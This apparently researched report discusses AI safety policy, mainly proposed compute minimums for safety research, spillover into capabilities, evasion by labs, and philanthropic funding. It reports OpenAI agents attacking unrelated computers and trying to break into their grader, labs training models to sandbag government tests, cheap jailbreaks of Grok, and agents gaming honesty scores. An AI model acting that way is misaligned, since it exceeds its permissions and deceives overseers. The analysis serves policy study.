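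A cynical answer to Trump's question is that regulation can protect the companies that ask for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. In July, Altman had said that labs needed a way to slow down that didn't look like regulatory capture or collusion.

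### Seventy, twenty-five and five

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, proposes that each frontier lab use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including all capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the federal government would do the pacing. The percentages are examples, and the non-profit, which put the plan together in about a week, calls all of it tentative.

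The table applies the plan to Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, using the rough split from the company's accounts and its 6% figure for safety. It counts free users as outside customers.

| | Outside customers | Safety research | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 34 | 4 | 62 |
| With a safety floor of 5% only | 34 | 5 | 61 |
| With the full plan | 70 | 25 | 5 |

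The full plan would cut capability research much more than the call for a third of research budgets, which would have left that research with 44 units. It would be better for revenue, because the lab would have twice as much computing to sell as before. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so at least some of the extra capacity would sell.

The customer minimum needs its own rules, because a lab could sell computing to a friendly company, have that company generate training data with it, and buy the data back. The lab could also train its next model on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from customers' use. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that computing sold to customers really went to them.

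The plan would apply these minimums in full only once AI can do all the work of software engineers. The team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin sooner, but all of them want a trial now, with a safety floor between 5% and 20%.

They also describe other ways to slow down. A government could stop labs from using any model less than about nine months old for AI research, or let independent assessors cap the risk each lab may run, perhaps at 1% a month. They think the cap would be the best system if assessors could measure the risk well. They discuss compute minimums partly because chip-hours are easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe.

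No law yet sets a minimum amount of compute for safety research. Gan points out that the White House Accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies joined, does not set an amount either. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with ideas for legislation, including risk assessments, a government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. The proposals listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* do not include a compute minimum.

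### Publication in place of classification

To enforce a legal minimum for safety compute directly, a regulator would have to decide which projects count as safety research. This would be hard because the lab would know far more about each project than the regulator, and most research would probably serve both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring labs to publish everything they do with the safety compute, an approach it credits to an idea from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

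Suppose a lab uses part of its safety compute to find a cheaper way to train models. Keeping the method secret might put it three months ahead of its rivals, but if it has to publish the code and results, they can use the method too and the lab gains no lead from the work it paid for. It would be better off using its unrestricted 5% for capability research and its safety compute for safety. Auditors could then mostly check whether the lab had published the work, without having to decide what counts as safety.

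Requiring labs to publish their safety research in full would make some of it less useful. To find out whether its newest model hides its intentions, a lab would ideally experiment on that model with the training methods it used. If it had to publish all the code, it would probably use an older model or a simplified copy, and the result might not hold for the newest model. Stricter publication rules would make the legal minimum easier to enforce, but the research may be less relevant to frontier models.

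The proposed compromise has several parts:

- The floor starts at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if the lab spends all of it on capability.
- The lab publishes the results of every job it runs on this compute, and the code too, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any gain in capability comes out.
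- The government adjusts the rules until the compute yields safety results without much capability, and then raises the floor to about 25%.

A lab could also meet the requirement by giving the compute to safety non-profits. The AI Futures Project suggests an alternative to publication, in which auditors confirm that the work is about safety and estimate how much it would improve the lab's own models. This would keep the research secret and realistic, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

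Some companies have less incentive to avoid publishing capability research. A company that sells chips or cloud computing can profit when everyone's models improve, and a lab can gain from being the first to turn a published idea into a product. Publication also spreads the capability to everyone else while removing the lab's private advantage, which is a problem for a policy meant to slow frontier development.

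### Spillover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of spillover. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this alignment method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People who compared answers preferred those of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

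RLHF had not made the small model more knowledgeable. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, and the researchers had to adjust it to limit the loss. So whether RLHF counts as capability research depends on whether capability means what a model could do in principle or what people can get it to do. A regulator concerned with the speed of the race would have to care about the second. OpenAI described the method publicly in early 2022 and still gained enormously from it when ChatGPT came out that November. Rivals adopted it too, so publishing this alignment research did not keep it from speeding up the industry.

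In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues examined a related problem, whether safety tests measure something other than general ability. They gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into a single capability score, which captured about three quarters of the variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and a correlation near 0 would mean they were unrelated.

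Some well-known safety tests mostly measured capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. For calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation depended on the measure used. It was about 0.95 for one common measure and only about 0.2 for another. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, did not generally improve with capability. More capable models were less safe on tests of knowledge useful for building weapons, because they knew more.

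A lab could exploit the first group of tests by training a bigger model, watching its truthfulness score rise, and reporting the training run as safety research. But a regulator cannot use the correlations to work out how much capability a given safety project produces. A test can correlate with capability because large models do well on it, even if nobody has done any safety research. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important. It is good if models become more truthful as they grow, but that weakens the case for spending a safety budget on truthfulness.

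Evidence since then supports the view that important kinds of safety do not develop on their own. In July 2026, according to Transformer, the research group FAR.AI found that two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood cheap jailbreaks, while tricking xAI's Grok 4.5 into helping with a cyberattack or weapons cost only about $60. A gap that wide is more likely due to differences in safeguards than in ability. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were among OpenAI's most capable, yet they attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them.

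None of this gives a usable number for spillover. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as capability research does, so 25 units of safety compute would have the effect of 5 units of capability research. Under the full plan, that would double the lab's effective capability budget from 5 units to 10.

### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in November 2026 to compare the two. It follows one lab through a "takeoff" of 18 months, from the point where AI can do all software engineering to the point where it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The lab divides its compute into three shares, for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

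x + s + i = 1

The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses:

pace ∝ √(x × total compute)

Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was, rather than to 50%. The pace also rises as models improve, because better models do research faster.

In Gan's starting position, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Suppose a regulator wants to move ten percentage points into safety. If they come from the customers' share, capability research keeps its 50% and the pace does not change. If they come from capability research, its share falls to 40% and the pace falls to √(40/50), or about 89%, of what it was.

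| | Research | Safety | Customers | Pace of research | Speed of safety learning | Value of service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Customers pay | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100% | 137% | 88% |
| Research pays | 40 | 15 | 45 | 89% | 137% | 100% |

In the last three columns, the lab's total compute and the quality of its models stay the same. Safety learning rises by only 37% when its compute triples, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of compute. The value of the service to customers also follows a square root, so it falls by only 12% when they lose 22% of their compute.

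Taking the compute from capability research still affects customers, because they wait longer for better models. With total compute doubling every six months, the ten-point cut would delay the end of the takeoff by about 1.3 months. Safety researchers would have that extra time to work, but the lab would also spend longer with models that are already dangerous. Slowing down therefore lowers the total risk only if safety research progresses fast enough.

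Whether safety compute should come only from customers or partly from research depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff. In the model, capability research ends at that point, which frees half of all compute. If customers can use it at once, they lose a lot with each month of delay, so they lose less by giving up the safety compute during the takeoff. If they can't use it, they lose little from delay, and research should give up some of the compute as well. The dividing line in Gan's main scenario is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff.

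Taking one percentage point of compute from research slows a lab less if research already gets a large share. Gan finds that above a research share of about 64%, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. OpenAI put only about half of its compute spending into research in 2025. A law that told both companies where to take the compute from could therefore be right for one and wrong for the other. The case for taking compute from research also grows with the amount taken, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

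Gan then asks how far extra safety compute would lower the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. He compares two plans that each allow customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. A constant safety share of nearly 15% lowers the risk from 75% to about 58%, while a better-timed plan lowers it to 51%. The better-timed plan puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start, because early safety knowledge gives protection for the rest of the takeoff. The safety share then shrinks in steps and reaches 5% when models have made half of their total gain in capability, at about month 15 of 18. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%.

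These results depend on assumed risks. Both the 75% and the judgement that good regulation could reduce it to 40% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would achieve exactly that reduction. The model can compare ways of using safety compute, but it cannot be evidence that safety research works, because that is one of its assumptions. Another is that the danger ends with the takeoff. When Gan lets the danger continue, one of the recommended rules leaves the risk of catastrophe above 99%.

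The AI Futures Project's plan begins with a small floor and raises it, which is compatible with Gan's result only if the trial is over before the takeoff begins. The two also differ about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project objects to its own compute minimums because they slow progress mostly while models are still fairly weak, and it would rather have the extra time later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan's plans that cut research do so mostly at the beginning. Which timing is better depends largely on how much safety research improves with smarter AI. Gan's baseline assumes no improvement. Gan finds that safety research productivity would have to more than triple during the takeoff before it could make sense to shift safety compute, relative to customers' compute, towards the end.

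Gan also tested what a regulator would most need to know before fixing the shares, using 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without spillover, where safety research did not also advance capability, a rule chosen in advance left the risk within 0.15 percentage points of what a better-informed regulator could have achieved with the same kind of rule, for the 11.5% sacrifice. With spillover, the gap rose to as much as 5.9 points. In the model, spillover reduces the sacrifice needed for safety research, because it speeds up the takeoff and brings customers better models sooner, so an informed regulator would require more safety research. A regulator trying to slow the frontier would count the spillover as a loss.

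Gan's square root, applied to Anthropic's figures, shows roughly how much the AI Futures Project's full plan would slow a lab. Cutting capability research from about 62 units to 5 would reduce its pace to about 28% of the present one, or about 40% with the non-profit's allowance for spillover.

### Rivals abroad

A lab that moves at 40% of its former speed may lose its lead to foreign companies that face no such law. The AI Futures Project estimates that American labs lead China by roughly four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped altogether, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. If Chinese labs could match the Americans' old speed, closing that one-year gap would take about 20 months with American labs moving at 40%, and the United States could speed up again before then.

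Most of the argument depends on the estimate of a year, which is one group's judgement. The AI Futures Project also argues that American labs cannot yet protect their models from another state's intelligence services. If a lab races ahead, China may steal the model it builds, whereas a slower lab would have time to improve its security. This argument is persuasive as long as security improves during the delay.

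Chinese labs could read whatever American labs were required to publish from their safety compute. That is desirable for a method that prevents AI deception, but much less so for a cheaper way to train models. The AI Futures Project would limit the publication requirement to safety research as long as the United States acts alone, and favours publishing all AI research only under an international agreement.

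Such an agreement looks distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leadership dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express draws on a game-theoretic model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to argue that Amodei was wrong to rely on a shortage of chips. In the relevant case, the leader pauses while the follower sprints. A greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower, whereas a shortage of chips does not change what it wants. Verification is also harder across borders, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Auditors inside American labs would solve this problem in the United States, but China would have to admit auditors as well.

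### Gaming and government power

Labs would have strong reasons to satisfy only the letter of the law. They could give safety researchers the oldest chips, unless the rule weighted chips by speed. They could generate training data in advance and use it later. They might also train models to do badly on the tests the government uses to decide whether to raise the minimums. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested skills and by having AI search the lab's records.

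Some evasion would be hard to punish because it would be legal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use, and doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that a determined company couldn't game. That criticism concerns risk reports, in which a company can choose its words. A count of chip-hours leaves less room for gaming, though chip-hours are not easy to measure either. Dean and Larsen hoped for an error of about six percentage points at best, which would let auditors tell a lab that met a 25% floor from one that ignored it. The trial floor of 5% is smaller than that error, so it would serve mainly to test the publishing rules.

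A government could abuse its powers over the labs. Transformer reports that the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the company is challenging this in court, so the worry is a current one. The AI Futures Project argues that compute minimums would be harder to abuse than risk assessments. Officials cannot easily use a minimum to punish a lab they dislike, because the same percentage applies to every frontier lab, whereas a risk assessor could be biased without anyone being able to prove it. Bribery would also be easier to detect. But someone still has to approve exceptions to publication, and that official could be generous to one lab and strict with another. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who supports deliberate pacing, has warned against concentrating oversight in a few companies, and an auditing company that could read every lab's secrets would be powerful.

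Equal percentages can also affect labs unequally. Some technology executives and investors fear that rules suggested by the largest labs would protect those labs from smaller competitors. The safety minimum alone would burden all labs in proportion to their compute. The 70% customer minimum is a bigger problem, because a new company that trains a frontier model before it has any customers could not comply. Legislators could exempt new companies temporarily, but that would give established labs a reason to move their research into new companies.

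### Filling the quota

A lab could also meet the floor with large experiments that nobody needs. At Anthropic, the full plan would multiply safety compute by about six. If the number of safety researchers stayed the same, output would slightly more than double under the formula Tadepalli used for AI progress. If safety research depends mainly on people's work, with an exponent of 0.2 for compute, output would rise by only about 44%.

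The sums are also large for the field. A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.2 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving planned to give in the whole year. Publishing the experiments would at least let other researchers point out wasteful ones. Giving some of the compute to universities and non-profits would probably do more good, because they have researchers who lack chips, though they would need time and engineers to use so many.

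The gradual start therefore makes sense, whatever one thinks of the final 25%. Labs could add safety staff as the compute increases, and Anthropic has shown that this can happen quickly. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that by late November the company had moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security, and had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

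## Charitable funding and the new AI fortunes

No law yet requires AI labs to fund safety research, and researchers outside the labs depend on some government grants and on gifts from a few rich people. Those gifts could soon become much larger, because the labs' founders and staff are becoming rich and many have promised to give away much of their wealth.

### Who pays now

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building the field. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026, though the 2025 and 2026 figures may also include policy work.

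The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the billionaire investor Jaan Tallinn. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, the fund's recent rounds focused on technical safety, policy, and keeping society free and fair as AI advances. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also funds safety research. Annual figures for these two funders' safety spending are hard to find, so nobody can say exactly how concentrated the field's funding is.

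The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is much richer than any of them. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $220 billion in May 2026 (Ransohoff, 2026, *The third wave of American philanthropy*). In September 2025 OpenAI's chairman announced $50 million in grants for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, but not for safety research (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). Worth More's *Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* notes that a private foundation has to pay out 5% of its assets a year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be about $11 billion, but it could spend all of it on causes other than AI safety.

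Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply a large share of the money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's share up to 2024 at well over half. Both figures could be right if Coefficient also made large policy grants in 2024, or if its share that year was unusually low.

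Coefficient Giving is such a large donor that its mistakes affect the whole field. It concedes that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had kept supporting such work in the meantime. Some groups also can't take much of its money. A conservative think tank is more persuasive if its donors are conservative, and many organisations want no single donor to supply more than half their budget. If an organisation with that limit raises $1 million elsewhere, it can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures, so the outside gift can add $2 million to its budget.

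For these reasons, Coefficient tells new donors that each dollar they give can do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' next dollar. Coefficient is trying to recruit those donors, so the estimate deserves some suspicion.

### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Coefficient promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that had started the month before. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant is nearly as large as Coefficient's total 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building.

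Resolution will get $108 million in any case. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs, so Coefficient can hold back about a third of the total if the group fails to grow. Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers, AI models for reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It doesn't plan any large training runs. Salaries will be well above what universities and non-profits usually pay, but they won't match the shares that frontier labs offer. A small part of the $108 million will go to researchers elsewhere.

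The group works on alignment theory, the attempt to establish by mathematical argument when an AI system will behave as intended. It argues that theory can now catch up with the labs because frontier models have become good enough to make real progress on theoretical problems, and because theory offers more ways to tell whether an answer is right.

Suppose a researcher asks a thousand AI agents to raise a model's score on a test of honesty. Some will find tricks that raise the score without making the model more honest, and the researcher may not notice. If the agents instead look for a proof, a mathematician or a computer can check each step and reject any proof that fails. The researcher can therefore use far more AI labour without trusting it.

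This is a good argument for automating proofs, but a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether a formal definition of "honest" captures what people mean by the word, and whether the assumptions hold for a real model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Resolution's experiments could help with that judgement. The group allows for failure, and says it would also be useful to find out why alignment is hard.

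Resolution hopes to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the labs, but the funding gap is still wide. If Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware's figures suggest, the whole grant would cover less than three months of that spending.

Coefficient took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, so the talks must have begun around when the group launched, if not earlier. That is quick for such a large grant to such a new organisation. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, less than a year after it explained why groups should avoid depending on a single donor. Resolution plans to raise money from others once it has results.

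### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

The value of the pledge rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. By November its value had tripled, although the founders had not promised anything more. At $83 a share, the $112 billion pledge equals about 1.35 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes its value by $1.35 billion. Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% up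 on their first day, which added about $19 billion to the pledge.

The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the plan needed shareholders' approval and that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed starting point. Anthropic had not said who would run the fund or when it would pay out. It suggested that the fund could make large donations to charities and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps those who lose work to AI. The fund is unlikely to pay for safety research, because Anthropic counts its own safety research as part of the business.

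About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic says that the founders' pledge, the staff scheme and the new fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the listing price.

### When the money could arrive

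Little of this can reach a charity soon. Mint reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic's first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, price and date of any sale in advance, and many then have to wait 60 days. WFTV reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so the $112 billion will stay mostly on paper until late November 2027.

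Even then, donors may give slowly. Many will use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction when they put in shares and lets them choose the charity later. Fortune (2026) reports that such accounts in the United States hold over $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it each year. At that rate, and with no investment growth, an employee who put in $10 million would have given charities about $5.8 million after three years. Adam Nash, who runs a donor-advised fund company that works with Anthropic, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier generations did. He has a commercial reason to say so, but people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have less reason to wait.

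Ransohoff projects a yearly charitable flow of $37 billion to $100 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*. Berger expects about $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that Berger's figure comes from a model and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. All these figures cover every charitable cause combined.

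The projections depend heavily on how fast rich people give. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that Ransohoff assumes they give about 10% of their wealth a year, whereas the wealthy have historically given 1% to 1.5%. At 10%, $37 billion a year implies a pool of $370 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5% of its $220 billion and the owners of the other $150 billion gave 1.5%, the total would be about $13 billion. The same contributor thinks the estimate could also be far too low.

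| Sum | What it is | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Over $400 million | Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025 | Given |
| $108 million | Unconditional part of the Resolution grant | Committed |
| $52 million | Rest of the Resolution grant | Depends on hiring and compute needs |
| Over $1 billion | Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2026 | Planned |
| $220 billion | OpenAI Foundation's stake, May 2026 | Owned, but in shares |
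| $112 billion | Anthropic founders' pledge, all causes | Promised, and mostly locked up until late 2027 |
| $75 billion | Anthropic's fund, all causes | Planned, with no timetable |
| $37–40 billion a year | New giving, all causes | Projected |

Safety research may get only a small part of the new money. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to global health programmes between 2026 and 2028. Their commitment for 2026 is $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient planned for AI safety that year. At least one Anthropic founder is donating to President Trump's savings accounts for children. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small part of the money could matter. If a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion a year went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year,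 twice what Coefficient planned for 2026.

### Too few people to spend it

The field already had trouble absorbing funding in the 2015 grant round. Zvi (2025), an adviser to Tallinn's fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that worthy applicants were still hard to find in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many good groups were outgrowing what the fund could give them.

AI safety funding is now short of people to choose the grants. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full time. If they direct $1 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to examine them. The headcount is a quick guess, and Hazell wrote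 partly to persuade readers to become grantmakers. But Favaloro, who made technical safety grants for Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, described the same bottleneck. Favaloro also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

If AI safety received $4 billion a year, the field would need 120 to 240 grantmakers to keep the workload per grantmaker at its present level. Bigger grants would save some of that labour. A grantmaker can investigate Resolution once instead of 80 projects that want $2 million each, but then a single misjudgement costs as much as 80 small ones.

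Trained researchers are also scarce, though many people want to become researchers. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that grew into MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. Berger, quoted by Hazell, says that MATS grew to several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, that it admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and that over 80% of former fellows work in the field. So each cohort turns away well over a thousand applicants. The British government's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Many of the rejected applicants presumably weren't good enough, but others may only have needed an experienced researcher to supervise them, and such supervisors take years to train.

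In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most with similar tactics. If newly rich lab employees give large sums to these groups, the spending will be conspicuous and opponents will organise against it. Leicht notes that heavy spending by the AI industry has already made some candidates avoid the subject altogether.

### What could use billions

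Others expect the field to be able to use far more money. People are a fairly cheap part of research. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the institute hopes to employ 30 to 100 of them by September 2027. A hundred mathematicians at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about a twentieth of Coefficient's planned AI safety grants for 2026.

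Compute costs much more. Outside researchers would need around $700 million a year to match the amount Anthropic's own safety staff seem to use. Automated research could raise the cost further, because a group that has learned to use AI agents well can double its spending without hiring anyone. The limit then becomes the number of people who can pick the right problems and check the answers. That limit may be fairly high for work like Resolution's, where computers can do some of the checking, but it is probably much lower for research that ends in a judgement about whether a model *seems* trustworthy.

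Coefficient Giving is trying to create organisations that can spend more. In September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious safety projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more for exceptional teams. Reid's reasons for giving faster to global health apply here too. Charities need time to hire and plan before they can handle large sums, and the best opportunities cost less to fund now than they will once other donors compete for them.

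All this weakens the simple claim that safety research is short of money. Climate work may get 20 times as much, but that doesn't show whether any good safety project lacks funding. In 2026, good projects at established technical non-profits often have the money they need. According to Astral Codex Ten, billionaires already fund most of the obvious things, except partisan groups and political candidates, which can't accept some kinds of institutional money. Anthropic's new fund won't help them because the company has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political contributions. Money is still scarce for research that needs a lot of compute and for good proposals that no grantmaker has had time to read.

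Donations also can't do much to change the labs' own budgets. A gift to an outside group pays for more safety research, but a company with as much cash as Anthropic still decides for itself how much of its compute goes to safety.

### Donors with a stake in the labs

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a safety non-profit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan takes this as a sign that if the next wave of grants comes from people who own shares in the labs, independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies.

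Such donors may also be reluctant to fund work that could lower the value of their shares. Suppose an Anthropic employee owns $20 million in shares and supports a group that reviews the company's safety claims. A damning report that lowers the share price by 5% costs the employee $1 million. Pledging the shares to charity doesn't remove the problem, because the loss then falls on the charities that expect the money, which may include the review group.

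Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that labs have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of the policy, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the kind of non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

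Critics think donors' interests already affect who gets money. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal proves little by itself, since a funder might doubt that protests work. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because Coefficient also funds many of the people who would investigate it. Transformer names Coefficient as its main funder, and Coefficient has also given grants to Epoch AI, whose estimates of the labs' spending are among the best available.

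### How the funders respond

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, so they no longer gain personally from it, but the amount they can give away still grows with Anthropic's share price. The stake was estimated at $500 million in November 2025 and is probably worth several times that now.

Coefficient went further in October 2026 by committing to give any future shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient makes these investments because some important safety work happens in businesses. The commitment is a better safeguard because the money leaves AI altogether and Coefficient's AI grants no longer depend on how those companies do. However,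 it apparently doesn't cover the couple's older stake in Anthropic.

Stan's warning also applies more to the future than to the present. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about another $10 billion in Good Ventures. The Anthropic stake was then worth about 2% of the combined total, and most of the money came from Facebook. For now, the largest funder of outside scrutiny would lose little if Anthropic's shares collapsed. It may be more exposed to AI as a whole, particularly if Moskovitz still holds many shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, which runs its own frontier lab.

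More donors would help, as Coefficient itself argues, but they would make funding steadier only if their wealth came from different sources. Fifty Anthropic employees who each give $10 million are less likely than a single donor to overlook important research, but a fall in Anthropic's value would leave them all with less to give at the same time.

### When AI shares fall

Investors had an early, brief experience of such a month in November 2026. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on the morning after its first day of trading, amid a wider slide in AI stocks that had begun before the listing. Gulf News quotes analysts who expected further falls. Most of the employees' shares were locked up, so they could do little to protect the value of what they planned to donate.

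Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people in the field how likely the frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. An 80% fall from the values in the table would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's stake to $44 billion. Spending 5% of that reduced stake each year would still provide $2.2 billion, more than twice what Coefficient planned to give to AI safety in 2026. A crash would therefore leave plenty of money for safety research if its owners chose to spend it that way.

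Groups that hire staff based on pledges are most at risk. Many non-profits learned this in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the charitable fund of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, could not pay the grants it had promised. Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity non-profit, on how gifts of Anthropic shares differ from the FTX money. FTX's creditors could demand back money that charities had already received, because it came from a fraud, but nobody could reclaim gifts of shares that were honestly earned.

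One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. That would be true if shares fell because the models had stopped improving. But shares could also fall because borrowing became expensive or investors lost patience, while the models stayed just as capable. The labs would then face pressure to cut any research that brings in no revenue, just when outside groups had less money to replace it.

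## State funding: the UK's Alignment Project

A government pays for research out of taxes, so it could keep paying safety researchers through a crash in AI stocks. Britain funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute is part of DSIT, the government's technology department, and is best known for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

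### How the fund chose its projects

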